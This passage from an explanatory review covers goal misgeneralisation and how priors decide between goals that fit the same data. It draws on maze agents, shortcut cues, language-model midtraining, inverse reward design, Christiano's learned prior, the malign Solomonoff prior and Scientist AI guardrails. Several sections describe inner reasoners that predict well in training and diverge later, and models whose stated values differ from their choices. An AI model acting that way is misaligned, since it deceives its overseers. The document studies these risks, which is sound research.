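where $G_n(w)$ is the average regret, estimated from those episodes.

They extend singular learning theory to this posterior. As in the earlier example of solutions A and B, each solution has a value of $\lambda$, and a lower $\lambda$ means a simpler solution. Suppose a proxy policy has a regret $\delta G$ higher than the intended policy but a complexity $\delta\lambda$ lower. The posterior then favours the proxy until $n$ reaches a critical value $n^*$, given approximately by

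$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Elliott and colleagues trained agents by gradient descent with the cheese in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The agents typically began by moving up or left with equal probability. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and later went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated complexity of these three policies averaged 28, 126 and 329 over 25 training runs.

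Taken at face value, these estimates show how the rarity of separating levels would affect the posterior. The last two policies differ in complexity by about 203. If the corner policy loses half the possible return in each separating level, and 2% of levels are separating levels, then $\delta G=0.01$ and $n^*$ is about 250,000 episodes. If only 0.2% are, $n^*$ is about 3 million. In both cases the agent has seen between 5,000 and 6,000 separating levels by the critical point, so their rarity delays the switch to the intended goal but doesn't prevent it. With no separating levels, $\delta G=0$ and regret never favours the intended policy.

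Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made standard agents slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, a change in the direction this calculation predicts. But the formula leaves out the weight prior, whose contribution stays constant as $n$ grows and could matter a lot when $n$ is small. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how closely gradient descent follows their posterior. The agents' progression from simple to complex policies fits the theory but doesn't show that either policy's probability matches its share of the posterior.

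### Image cues that predict equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave image classifiers a similar choice. Their pictures showed simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, each of the four cues predicted the label perfectly. With three classes, for example, every object of the first colour also had the first shape, scale and orientation. The test images contained all combinations, so a network that relied only on colour would score 100% when the researchers marked its answers by colour and 33% when they marked them by any other cue.

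The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The other cues had almost no influence on the fully connected network and the transformer, but the ResNet also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks relied most on scale. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

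To relate these preferences to weight space, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on all combinations of cues, with labels that followed a single cue. They then moved the weights a random distance, retrained on the ambiguous data, and recorded how far the weights could be moved before the network switched to another cue. They also measured each cue's complexity by the size of the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels.

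| Cue | Rank in the ResNet's preferences | Rank by distance before switching | Weights needed to memorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| orientation | 4 | 4 | over 273,000 |

Scimeca and colleagues also joined pairs of solutions by curved paths along which the training error stayed near zero. Most networks on the path from a colour solution to an orientation solution relied on colour. They conclude that solutions that rely on simple cues occupy much more of weight space, which would fit the earlier evidence that random networks favour simple functions.

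If that is right, the prior largely determines which cue the network uses, since the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data equally well are proportional to their prior probabilities. But the distances show where gradient descent goes from a given starting point, not posterior probability. They are also a poor guide to volume in a high-dimensional space. A region that is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume, so even an accurate ranking of widths would not give the odds between cues.

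Networks may also favour one cue over another because they learn it faster. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They found that networks can rely too heavily on an available feature even when another is more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs for others. Networks learn a feature fastest when it matches the kernel's eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. Gradient descent could therefore fit the labels with colour, leaving little error to make the network learn shape, even if solutions based on shape had a large share of the posterior probability.

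### Colour, shape and the order of training

Some agents rely more on colour and others more on shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour, in 89% of 102 trials. In a similar but much larger experiment, described in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents with convolutional networks to find an object of one colour and shape, but shape usually had more influence than colour on what the agents pursued later. The two experiments used different objects, colours and images, any of which could affect how easily a network detects a feature. In the linear example, changing the units alone shifted reliance from one feature to another.

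Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object on three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time. Each training maze had contained only one object, so the rewards never required a consistent ranking. The agents' preferences in situations that training did not cover were far from random, which is good evidence of a stable bias.

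The same study also gives evidence against treating these agents as samples from a posterior. Most of them learned to find one object and then a second, and features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Because likelihood terms multiply, an exact posterior given both sets of levels would be the same in either order, so the difference must come from the training process.

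### Ensembles trained on ambiguous data

Ensembles give some indication of whether separately trained networks spread over the possible solutions as a posterior would. In the first dataset of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each of several features predicts the label through an equally complicated pattern of five bands. Networks with different random starting weights relied on different features, and combining them in an ensemble improved accuracy. An exact posterior would also divide its probability among these features if the prior treated them alike.

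The second dataset combines a simple but noisy feature with several more complicated, more reliable ones. Every network relied on the noisy feature alone, so they all made the same mistakes and averaging their predictions didn't help. The training data did distinguish between the features, because the complicated ones predicted the labels better. With enough examples, an exact posterior should therefore move towards networks that use the complicated features, provided the prior gives such networks some probability. So the fact that every network in an ensemble relies on the same cue is poor evidence that the posterior favours networks that rely on it.

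*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) also describes ordinary ensembles as ineffective against this bias, and instead trains networks to differ from one another. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains networks to agree on the training data and disagree on unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting. In the paper's example, this finds a more complex solution that ordinary training ignores. A few labels from the deployment setting can then determine which network to keep. Like the measurement points for function-space priors, the unlabelled inputs help only if they include cases where the cues predict different labels.

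Few experiments sample the posterior when several cues fit the training data. The main example is Shift-MNIST, where the Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP solution after the pixels that revealed the label were removed. But accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the posterior relied on those pixels.

### Language models with two possible motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a similar test on language models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose a ship and crew for a trading run, and could do so either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. In a step called *midtraining*, they first read 190 million tokens of invented documents describing dispatchers with one of the two motives. They then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

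The table shows how often the largest model followed the motive from its midtraining when the two motives conflicted. In the last column, 164 of the examples (2%) showed a choice that fitted only the opposite motive.

| Motive in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|
| follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column is strong evidence that earlier training can decide between two motives that fit the later data equally well. Baines and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2026) with showing this effect first. Midtraining acts here like the pre-trained priors in the previous section, and the documents it uses do distinguish the two motives.

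Baines and colleagues interpret the second column as a sign that midtraining is brittle, and it is for anyone whose training set might contain a few bad examples. But the sharp change is also compatible with a strong prior, because those 164 examples were the only evidence about which motive was right, and they all favored the same one. If a Bayesian learner starts with odds of nine to one on the charter, and each such example is twice as likely under the profit motive, four examples are enough to make the profit motive more likely. The model midtrained on profit changed less than this simple calculation would predict.

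The charter-trained model discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much after the 2% change as before it, so the change in its choices did not show in its statements.

The training method also affected the models' choices. With a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, supervised training on ambiguous examples led to 34% more charter choices after charter midtraining than after midtraining on unrelated documents. With reinforcement learning on an equally ambiguous task, the difference was 8%, and the models mostly chose profit. Neither method provided evidence about which motive to follow when the two conflict, so the prior and the data cannot fully explain the result.

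### What a direct test would need

The experiments on trained agents, image classifiers and language models show that neural networks generalize from ambiguous data in consistent ways, and that earlier training, architecture and training method can all affect how they do so. Since nearly all the systems were trained by gradient descent, the results don't show how the posterior divides its probability between the goals or cues that fit the data.

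Other research suggests that gradient training and Bayesian sampling may often produce similar results. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that stochastic gradient descent finds a particular function with an estimate of that function's posterior probability. The posterior was the main factor, but settings such as batch size and learning rate had smaller effects. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* compares gradient training with random sampling of weights that fit the data, and finds that gradient training's accuracy advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) supports a weaker link, in which volume helps to explain which region of solutions training reaches but not where it stops within that region. Even small departures from the posterior could matter when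 two cues have similar posterior probabilities, because a different learning rate might then change which cue the network learns.

A direct test would keep the architecture and the ambiguous data fixed, sample networks from the posterior, and count how many follow each cue on inputs where the cues lead to different predictions. It would then repeat the count with a different prior and compare both results with networks trained by gradient descent. The starting weights would have to stay the same when the prior changes, because they can also act as a prior.

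This would take an enormous amount of computation for a ResNet, as Izmailov and colleagues found with HMC. A chain could also stay among the colour solutions and never reach the shape solutions, so its samples would give the wrong proportions of the two.

The small network with seven binary inputs avoids these problems. Suppose it is trained on the 64 inputs whose first and last features are equal, with that shared value as the label. Drawing random weights from the prior and keeping only the networks that get all 64 labels right gives exact posterior samples for noise-free labels. If "copy the first feature" is among the thousand most common functions, the frequency rule found by Valle Pérez and colleagues gives it a probability of at least one in 89,000. They drew ten billion networks, and the same number of draws here would then produce more than 100,000 that fit. With equal prior variances,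 the first and last features should have equal influence on predictions for the other 64 inputs. One could then give the first feature's weights a larger prior variance and measure how far the posterior shifts towards that feature, and whether networks trained by gradient descent shift with it.

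## Whether a prior can encode the intended goal

When two goals fit the training data equally well, the prior decides between them. The delivery robot will reach the parcel desk in a building where the green sign hangs somewhere else only if its prior favours "go to the desk" over "go to the sign". Engineers can't list in advance every cue that happens to coincide with the goal in training, so they need a general rule that favours the intended goal without naming it. The oldest candidate is a preference for simpler hypotheses.

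### Simplicity depends on the language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why simplicity alone can't settle the matter. He defined an object as *grue* if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

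Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose someone grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers blue objects examined before the date and green ones not examined by then. This person would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

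Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of language (formally, a universal Turing machine) as a big open question with no answer in sight. A theorem guarantees that changing the language changes every string's complexity by at most a constant. But a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so changing one hypothesis's complexity by 10 bits shifts its odds against another by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If "go to the desk" and "go to the sign" take 20 bits each, the odds are even. A language with a built-in word for the desk might cut the first to 10 bits, making the odds 1,024 to 1 for the desk, and a built-in word for the sign instead would reverse those odds.

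More data cannot correct a bad choice of language if the desk and the sign are together in every training run. No observation then favours either goal, so the factor of 1,024 never shrinks. The usual defence, that data eventually correct the choice, concerns the *Solomonoff prior*, which weights every possible program by its length in this way. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that versions of this prior based on different languages converge as data accumulate. For example, ten observations that are each twice as likely under the disfavoured hypothesis would cancel a 10-bit disadvantage.

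So a simplicity prior can overwhelmingly favour the desk if someone chooses a language in which the desk is easy to describe, but the preference then comes from the person who chose the language.

### Values and mistakes

Perhaps the robot could learn what people want by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from a person's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the robot also has to work out which parts of the behaviour reflect their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations are not enough to do this.

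They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$ and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour. Suppose a courier always walks to the parcel desk. At least three explanations fit:

| Courier | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| rational | $R$: reaching the desk is good | picks the best action |
| anti-rational | $-R$: reaching the desk is bad | picks the worst action |
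| indifferent | zero everywhere | follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward |

To help, a robot needs to identify which courier it is watching, because it should bring the first closer to the desk and keep the second away from it.

New buildings would not help, because all three couriers would still walk to the desk if the sign and the desk were apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the ambiguity remains. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function it can't rule out.

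A simplicity prior makes this problem worse, although it usually makes learning possible despite results of this kind. Any explanation of the courier contains enough information to compute the courier's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent explanation is that program plus a few extra instructions, so its length is close to the minimum. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, also turns any explanation into its anti-rational twin.

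The true explanation is probably much longer. An irrelevant number that people have just seen can change how much they are willing to pay for something. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes has to specify the size of each such effect and define what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree across cultures about what counts as a mistake, and even change their own minds. If specifying all this takes 100 bits more than describing the behaviour alone, the prior favours the indifferent explanation by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1.

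They prove that the degenerate explanations are short, given a language in which operations such as negation are short. The claim that the true explanation is long is a plausible conjecture. The argument about minus signs is weaker. If the two signs add 10 bits in total, the rational courier is about a thousand times more probable than the anti-rational one, which many people would accept as an answer. The indifferent courier is harder to dismiss. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove it, because following a routine takes no longer than the behaviour itself.

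### Assumptions about how people plan

Most practical methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner. The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, under which people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A noisily rational courier with two options walks to the desk 73% of the time if doing so is worth 1 more than the alternative, and 27% of the time if it is worth 1 less. Ten walks to the desk then favour the first reward function over the second by about 22,000 to 1. Without the assumption, the same ten walks would not favour either function, because the courier could also be anti-rational or indifferent.

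The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone trying to give up smoking lit ten cigarettes in a row, the odds would again be 22,000 to 1, this time in favour of wanting to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. This helps with the biases it covers. They also cite a more flexible method, which they call a promising first attempt. It starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

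People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would suffice.

Another possible source of information is the process that produces the behaviour. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is stronger. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could inspect the calculation could tell the motives apart if they knew what each quantity in it represented,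 which is itself a hard problem for a human brain.

### A written reward function as evidence

Engineers can also write the reward function themselves, but it is reliable only for the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward function as evidence about the intended reward rather than its definition.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on a map of dirt and grass. Later the robot works on a map that also contains lava, which she never considered. The reward of a route is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts how much of each terrain the route crosses and $w$ gives each terrain a weight. The engineer wrote down weights $\tilde w$, and the robot infers the true weights from

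$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average terrain count when the robot follows $\tilde w$ on the training map, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. The formula favours true weights under which her choice led to good behaviour on the training map.

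That map has no lava, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every alternative in $Z(w)$. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the weight on lava. By the identity for the conditional prior, that weight's posterior given the other weights is the same as its prior given them.

The robot's next move depends on how it uses this uncertainty. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be $-5$, $0$ or $5$, and the robot can either cross one square of lava or take a longer route around it.

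| Route | Lava weight −5 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| across the lava | −9 | −4 | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives into the lava, while one that maximises the worst-case reward goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a rule of the second kind. The prior in this example contains no information that lava is harmful. It only leaves the possibility open, and the cautious rule makes the robot avoid the lava. The researchers acknowledge that the same rule would steer the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

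Cautious planning also requires a reference point for the features. Subtracting the same amount from every route's features doesn't affect how the routes compare when the reward is known, but when it is uncertain, this can change which route has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features of the training map to zero. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

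In simulations, this robot drove into lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written. One test resembled the two-feature problem. Two sensors gave matching readings on every square of the training map, but on lava one registered grass and the other registered the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors registered as the target. In a harder version, the robot's input was 50 noisy measurements whose pattern varied with the terrain, and nothing in it directly identified lava. The robot still avoided lava when the engineer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. When her reward relied on a classifier that distinguished only dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

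The method needs features that can distinguish lava from safe ground, and a prior that gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of those amounts probably can't express "avoid lava, prefer dirt to grass", so the prior would give the true reward no probability.

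One suggestion is to ask the engineer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea but still uses a fixed training environment and features chosen in advance. If the engineer judges each proposed reward function by what the robot does on a map without lava, her answers give no information about lava, however many questions she answers.

### Learning the prior from human judgement

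Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, proposed getting the prior from people. He argues that a neural network's implicit prior is a safety problem because it is worse than a thoughtful person's beliefs. The prior doesn't include logic, causal reasoning or the knowledge that a predictor must exist in the world it is predicting. A network might therefore fit its data best by learning a reasoner with better beliefs and using it to make the predictions.

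A simplicity prior favours describing the data through a capable reasoner when this takes fewer bits than describing them directly. Suppose the direct description takes 1,000 bits, while a program for the reasoner takes 300 and describing the data using its better beliefs takes another 500. The description that uses the reasoner is 200 bits shorter, so the prior favours it by $2^{200}$ to 1. Christiano expects the simplest good reasoners to pursue goals, but those goals may not match the designer's. Such a reasoner could predict well throughout training and behave differently later.

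His remedy is to start with a prior good enough that no inner reasoner can beat it. Let $D$ be the labelled data and $D^*$ the new questions, which may be of a different kind. The proposal works as follows:

1. Write a few pages of background material, $Z$, containing assumptions, rules for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities.
2. Ask people how plausible $Z$ is before they look at the data. This gives $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$.
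3. Ask people to answer questions drawn from both $D$ and $D^*$, taking $Z$ as true.
4. Train a network $f(y\mid x,Z)$ to predict their answers.
5. Search for the text $Z^*$ that maximises

$$\log\mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z).$$

6. Answer the new questions with $f(y^*\mid x^*,Z^*)$.

The fifth step applies Bayes' rule, with people supplying the prior. Nobody has to read the whole dataset, because each judgement concerns either the background text or one question. The network also never has to extrapolate from one kind of question to the other, because people have answered examples of both.

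For the delivery robot, one background text might state that delivery robots should take parcels to desks, and another that they should take them to green signs. Both texts predict every training run perfectly, so they have the same sum. If people find the first text a thousand times more plausible, the posterior odds are a thousand to one in favor of the desk.

Christiano notes that searching over texts may be much harder than fitting a network directly, in which case developers would have little reason to use the method. A $Z$ of only a few pages also limits the system to what a person could conclude from reading it. To loosen this limit, he suggests letting $Z$ grow to the size of a library and having AI systems help people evaluate it, for instance by debating what it implies. But those systems are trained networks, and they too may have to generalise from the old data to the new questions.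 In later discussion he became less optimistic about compressing the data into such a text. A $Z$ that holds everything a neural network has learned might look much like the network's weights, and people would then have to judge the plausibility of something they can't read.

The learned prior could also be unsafe. Training $f$ on people's answers rewards it for generalising as they do, but a network with other aims could give the same answers while doing so served those aims. Suppose $f$ learns from $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ questions of the same kind. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time, there is about a 10% chance of seeing one during training and a 63% chance of at least one in use. Christiano accepts that his method guarantees good answers only on average. He regards this as progress because, without human judgements about the new questions,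 nobody could recognise a bad answer.

### The dispute over the Solomonoff prior

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) describes a more extreme version of Christiano's worry about inner reasoners. The programs in the Solomonoff prior include simulations of entire universes with simple laws. Some of those universes could contain intelligent beings who work out that someone elsewhere is using this prior to make an important decision. They could make their universe's output match that person's data so far and then diverge in a way that suits them. Simple laws take few bits to write down, so such a program might be short enough to have a substantial share of the posterior.

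The manipulative program and an honest one make the same predictions up to the decision, so the training data can't separate them, and only their lengths distinguish them.

One objection is that the Solomonoff prior cannot be computed, so beings inside a computable universe could not know exactly what it predicts. A reply in the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is that we can assume competent beings would find a good approximation, as we do when predicting any capable agent whose methods we don't know. The combined effect of these beings is also unclear, because they would want different outcomes and some might prefer the honest continuation.

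Cole Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he now takes the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts, although every real predictor is. Wyeth thinks this mistake could make the predictor vulnerable to manipulation, but he still has many reservations. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. If he is right, choosing another programming language or another measure of simplicity would not remove it.

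Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so no experiment can settle the dispute directly. For neural networks, the practical question is whether a goal-directed reasoner is ever a simpler way to fit the data than a direct solution. Evidence that random networks favour simple functions doesn't resolve this, because in the bit-counting example above the reasoner is part of the simpler solution.

### Scientist AI

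A different response is to build a system that has no goals and only reports probabilities. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It consists of a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. Its posterior is over theories written as logical statements, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a posterior over weights.

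The prior probability of a theory halves with each bit needed to express it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against theories with hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. They add that a computer with limited processing power that uses some of it on secret plans has less left for accurate predictions. Christiano's argument directly challenges the first point, because the agent might save more bits by explaining the data better than its instructions add. Bengio and colleagues cite his concern and say that it needs more research.

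The main safety benefit comes from averaging over theories. Suppose two equally long theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will cause harm. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, whereas Scientist AI would report a 50% probability of harm. It could then serve as a *guardrail* that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Similarly, if a safety rule is ambiguous and some plausible reading forbids an action, the guardrail can block it without deciding which reading is correct. This is relevant to goal misgeneralization, which the paper illustrates with CoinRun, because the guardrail would account for both possible goals.

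The weight the prior gives to theories that predict harm depends on the language in which the theories are written. If the theory that predicts harm is the same length as its rival, its share of the posterior is 50%. In a language that makes it 10 bits longer than its rival, its share is about 0.1% with the same data, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. The paper describes the choice of language as an important question and leaves it open.

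*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) makes this dependence on the prior precise. Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $P(i^*)$ its prior probability. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, however long the data continue. With $\delta=0.1$, for example, there is at least a 90% chance that the true theory always keeps a tenth of its prior probability. It follows that, with the same probability,

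$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\;\le\;\sup_i\frac{P(i\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The guardrail can't calculate the left side, because that requires knowing which theory is true, but it can calculate the numerator on the right for each theory. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the guardrail has to keep the risk below 1%. With $\delta=0.1$, it must block any action for which some theory's posterior probability times its predicted risk exceeds one in a million. A theory with a posterior probability of 1% and a predicted risk of 0.1% would be enough to block an action. In a language that makes the true theory 10 bits longer, the limit falls to about one in a billion. The guarantee holds as long as the prior includes the true theory, but if the prior gives that theory too little probability, the guardrail becomes so strict that it blocks nearly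 everything.

### Objections and later work on Scientist AI

Some critics doubt that such a system would lack goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful hypothesis generator is likely to form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could have the same effect as persistent goals, even without any hidden intention. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even if it worked, it would have the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent.

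The follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, addresses some of these concerns. Its training data distinguish facts from *communication acts*, so "the manual states that the robot should go to the sign" records only what someone wrote, and the predictor has to infer whether the manual is right. No training signal depends on what happens after a prediction is released. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among random ones with similar training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If the fraction is one in a million and training raises it at most a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in ten thousand.

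They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such coordination. But they say this argument could fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the training loss is flat (the silent directions of the earlier sections). Those directions contain many predictors, so dangerous predictors may then be much more common.

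The safety result is also relative to the exact posterior. More computation brings the predictor closer to that posterior, but the posterior's answers still come from the prior on questions the data do not settle. Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring short descriptions. Whether the resulting posterior would identify every relevant danger is a question they treat separately. They do not guarantee that the system would converge to the truth on moral questions.

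Consistency doesn't show that a prior favors the intended goal. A well-trained Scientist AI should give the same probability whether it answers a question directly or averages over possible explanations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models already do this without special training. But a system that gives the desk 80% and the sign 20% can pass such a test perfectly, and so can one with the two numbers reversed.

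### Whether the specification problem has only moved

In each of these proposals, people supply the information about the intended goal when they choose the programming language, the list of human biases, the terrain features or the judgements of plausibility. A sceptic can conclude that engineers still have to specify the goal, only now in the prior. An engineer who knows enough to write a prior that favours the desk could have put the desk in the reward function, or collected training data from a building where the sign hangs elsewhere.

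This is largely true. No formal property of a hypothesis, such as its length, marks it as the one the designer meant. For example, Zou and Liu's language model could produce only a default prior once the features had no meaningful names. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is similar, but it holds even with unlimited data about behaviour.

But moving the problem can make it easier, because one general judgement may cover many coincidences that nobody has thought of. Suppose the engineers look at 20 tasks in which an object always appears with some marker, such as a shop with its logo or a bus stop with its pole, and judge each time that a robot should aim for the object. Suppose also that the prior treats the proportion of such tasks in which the object is the right goal as unknown, with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 before the judgements. After the 20 judgements, the probability that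 the object is the right goal in a new task of this kind is $21/22$, or about 95%. The robot would favour the desk over the sign even though no engineer had considered that pair. A reward function written for one building, or a dataset from it, could not do this.

Some evidence suggests that information from people can work this way in practice. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, documents containing general descriptions of dispatchers' motives settled most of the ambiguous cases, though nobody had specified the right choice for each one. But a small share of contrary examples in later training could undo much of the effect.

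The calculation with 20 tasks also relies on the engineers to supply the category of objects and their markers. The calculation helps only if the robot's representation of the world places the desk and the sign in that category, much as avoiding lava required features that could distinguish lava from dirt. If the robot had instead learned to turn towards the brightest part of the hall, because every training building had its desk by a window, the 20 judgements would not apply, and the odds between the desk and the light would stay where the original prior had put them. A prior that gave both goals reasonable probability would at least let the robot notice that it had to ask someone when the desk and the window were apart.
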